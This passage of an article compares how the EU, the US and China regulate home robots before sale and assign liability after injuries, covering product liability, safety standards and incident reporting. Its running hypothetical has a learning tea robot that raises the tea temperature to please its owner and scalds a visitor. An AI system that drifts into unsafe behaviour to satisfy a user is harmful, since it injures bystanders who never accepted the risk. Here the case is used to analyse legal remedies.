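To avoid overlapping rules, lawmakers removed machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A maker that starts selling a robot in January 2027 may therefore have about 18 months before these duties begin.

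If the tea robot counts as a household appliance instead, the rules on radio equipment would probably cover it because it uses Wi-Fi. Radio equipment is still on the AI Act's direct list, so the maker could have to follow different procedures for the same robot.

The amendment also changed the definition of a "safety component", which now covers any part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people. According to the preamble, functions meant only for convenience aren't safety functions. Planning how to serve tea is a convenience, but a mistake can scald someone. The planner may therefore still qualify under the second part of the definition, though makers have an interest in arguing that it doesn't.

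### Who pays in Europe

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

Some countries may be late in putting the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law. Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. An injured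 person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it.

As before, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software now counts as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from the maker's own software update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes either. Courts deciding whether a robot is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

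Proving a defect in a neural network could still be beyond most people, so the directive shifts part of the burden:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, as Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains.
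- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It may also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. A robot maker might argue that nobody could have foreseen what its robot would learn, but that argument seems weak, because the company chose to sell a robot that keeps learning and knew its behaviour would be hard to foresee.

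### What American regulators can do

No American agency has to approve a home robot before it goes on sale. A lawyer writing for Mondaq concludes that no coherent US framework governs home humanoids, because the existing rules were written for robot vacuum cleaners and factory arms.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects employees, so if the tea robot worked in a care home, OSHA could act to protect the nurses but not the residents. OSHA has no standard specific to robots, but its general rules require employers to shut off and lock a machine's power before maintenance. Many of the deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and a voluntary standard can help OSHA show that a hazard is recognised. The main American voluntary standard for industrial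 robots dates from October 2025 and adopts ISO's revised rules, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. In 2025 the maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550, which is less than the price of many robots.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for products in the home. It can order recalls, ban products and write mandatory standards, but it must rely on a voluntary standard if that would reduce the risk enough and most companies are likely to follow it. It mostly acts after a product is on sale. Its capacity to act is in doubt because President Trump removed three of its five commissioners in 2025.

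In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would treat AI systems as products under federal liability law. For now, most claims over robot injuries would depend on state law.

### One burn, three claims

Suppose the woman in the armchair keeps complaining that her tea is lukewarm, so over six months the robot learns to serve it hotter. One afternoon it spills a cup of tea at 70°C on a visitor's leg. An American lawyer would consider three kinds of claim.

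A *manufacturing defect* means this particular robot differs from what its maker intended. If the thermometer was faulty and read 50°C, the visitor has a fairly simple claim, because an expert can compare the part with a working one. But if the thermometer was accurate, the robot did what it had learned to do. Comparing it with other robots of the same model won't help much, since each has learned different habits in a different home.

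A *design defect* is a fault in the plan for the whole model. In many states the visitor would have to show that a reasonable alternative design, most obviously one with a maximum temperature that learning can't change, would have prevented the burn. Mondaq's lawyer asks what counts as the "design" when a neural network keeps changing. The maker could argue that it is the software on the day of sale, which served tea at a safe temperature. The visitor's best reply is probably that the maker decided before selling any robots to let the temperature rise without a limit, and that this decision is part of the design. This reply is weaker if the robot has changed in a subtler way, such as in how it judges whether someone is holding the cup, because there may be no simple limit that the maker forgot to set.

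For *failure to warn*, the visitor would argue that the maker should have explained that the tea might get hotter. Mondaq's lawyer thinks this may be the most immediately usable claim against makers of home robots. The claim is harder to make here because the visitor never saw the manual, and the maker couldn't have described a habit the robot hadn't yet learned. A general warning that "behaviour may change" wouldn't tell anyone to be careful with the cup. Some states also require warnings about dangers discovered after sale, and a maker that receives data from its robots may find it hard to say it didn't know about them.

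For all three claims, the visitor would need the robot's logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the model that was running. The robot's maker might blame the company that supplied the model, or the woman for asking for hotter tea.

In the EU, the same visitor could have a much stronger case. The Machinery Regulation forbids changes to a robot's settings that could create a hazard, including changes made while the robot learns. If that regulation covers the robot, the missing temperature limit probably breaks a mandatory safety rule, and the court would then presume a defect.

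### China's standard system

On 28 February 2026, China's industry ministry presented a national standard system for humanoids and "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical body. Robot Today reports that more than 120 organisations helped develop it, including the robot makers Unitree and AgiBot. The system has six parts: common terms, computing and AI models, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

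The safety and ethics part of the Chinese standard system covers functional safety, interaction with people and privacy, and calls for robots in public or mixed spaces to give priority to humans. Robot Today describes this as explicit regulation, which may be too strong, because a standard system in China is normally a plan for a family of standards. Only those the government issues as mandatory national standards bind every manufacturer. The call for human priority may or may not lead to a precise rule about when a robot must stop.

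The system also grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5, and the robot keeps the same grade wherever it works. By contrast, ISO now assesses a particular robot in a particular job and place. A high grade might show that the tea robot can plan a complicated task, but not that it can safely hand a hot cup to someone with arthritis.

### Who must prove what

| | Before the robot enters a home | After an injury |
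|---|---|---|
| European Union | The maker must document that the robot meets mandatory requirements. An outside body must assess self-evolving safety systems in machinery. | The injured person must prove a defect and a causal link, but courts can presume either one. |
| United States | The maker generally doesn't have to prove anything to a federal regulator. | The injured person must prove the claim under state law. |
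| China | The maker must meet any mandatory standards that apply. Much of the humanoid system still has to become detailed standards. | The producer is liable for harm from a defect, without proof of carelessness. |

The European requirement is the strictest of the three, but it is weaker than medicine approval, where a regulator reviews the evidence before any sale. The maker judges its own work on most of the robot, and an authority may never read the file unless something goes wrong.

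### Strict rules now or later

The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 amid concern about over-regulation (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament split over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

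The case for strict rules now is that compensation can't undo a broken hip, and that visitors never agreed to the risk. Building a safety feature into a new design is also cheaper than adding it to 10,000 robots already in people's homes.

Liability alone may not give makers enough reason to add a safety feature. Suppose 10,000 robots cause 12 burns a year and each successful claim costs the maker $20,000. If every victim claims, the burns cost the maker $24 per robot per year, so a feature that prevents them for $10 per robot per year pays for itself. If only one victim in ten claims, the cost falls to $2.40 and the maker saves money by leaving the feature out. Rules that make claims easier to prove therefore affect how robots are designed as well as how victims are compensated.

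Opponents of strict rules can reply that lawmakers don't yet know which requirements prevent injuries. A rule against falling might keep a useful humanoid out of homes even if it falls more gently than the person it would have helped. Paperwork also costs small companies proportionally more than large ones. The EU's experience supports part of this argument, since lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards companies needed weren't ready.

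Nobody can use injury rates to settle the matter yet, because too few robots work in homes under any set of rules. The argument for delay is weakest where engineers already have a reliable test, such as for a maximum temperature or a stop button. It is stronger for abilities that have no agreed test, such as recognising that someone has fallen asleep. A law that required proof of such abilities today might keep robots out of homes or encourage companies to produce documents that look impressive but mean nothing.

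### Reporting injuries

American employers must already tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24. Companies must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission must usually keep those reports confidential unless it takes action or the company agrees to publication, so another company designing a similar gripper may never learn what went wrong.

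In the EU, makers of consumer products must notify the authorities of accidents that kill or seriously harm someone. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have also had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a flaw that attackers are exploiting, according to Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026). A maker may therefore have to report a hacked robot even if nobody gets hurt.

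New information takes longer to change the Machinery Regulation's list of high-risk products. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), member states had to send accident data by 20 July 2025 and must do so every five years, and the Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes. If home robots begin to injure people in 2027, the next regular collection will be in 2030, although a worried government can ask for an assessment sooner.

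None of these systems records how many hours robots spend near people, so none can produce an injury rate for home robots. Each report should also include the software version because, without it, an investigator can't tell whether an update fixed the problem.

Near misses are the incidents most likely to go unreported. The Machinery Regulation calls for governments to provide information about known "close calls", but it doesn't require households to record them. If someone catches a cup slipping from a robot's grip before it spills, the robot's maker may never hear about it.
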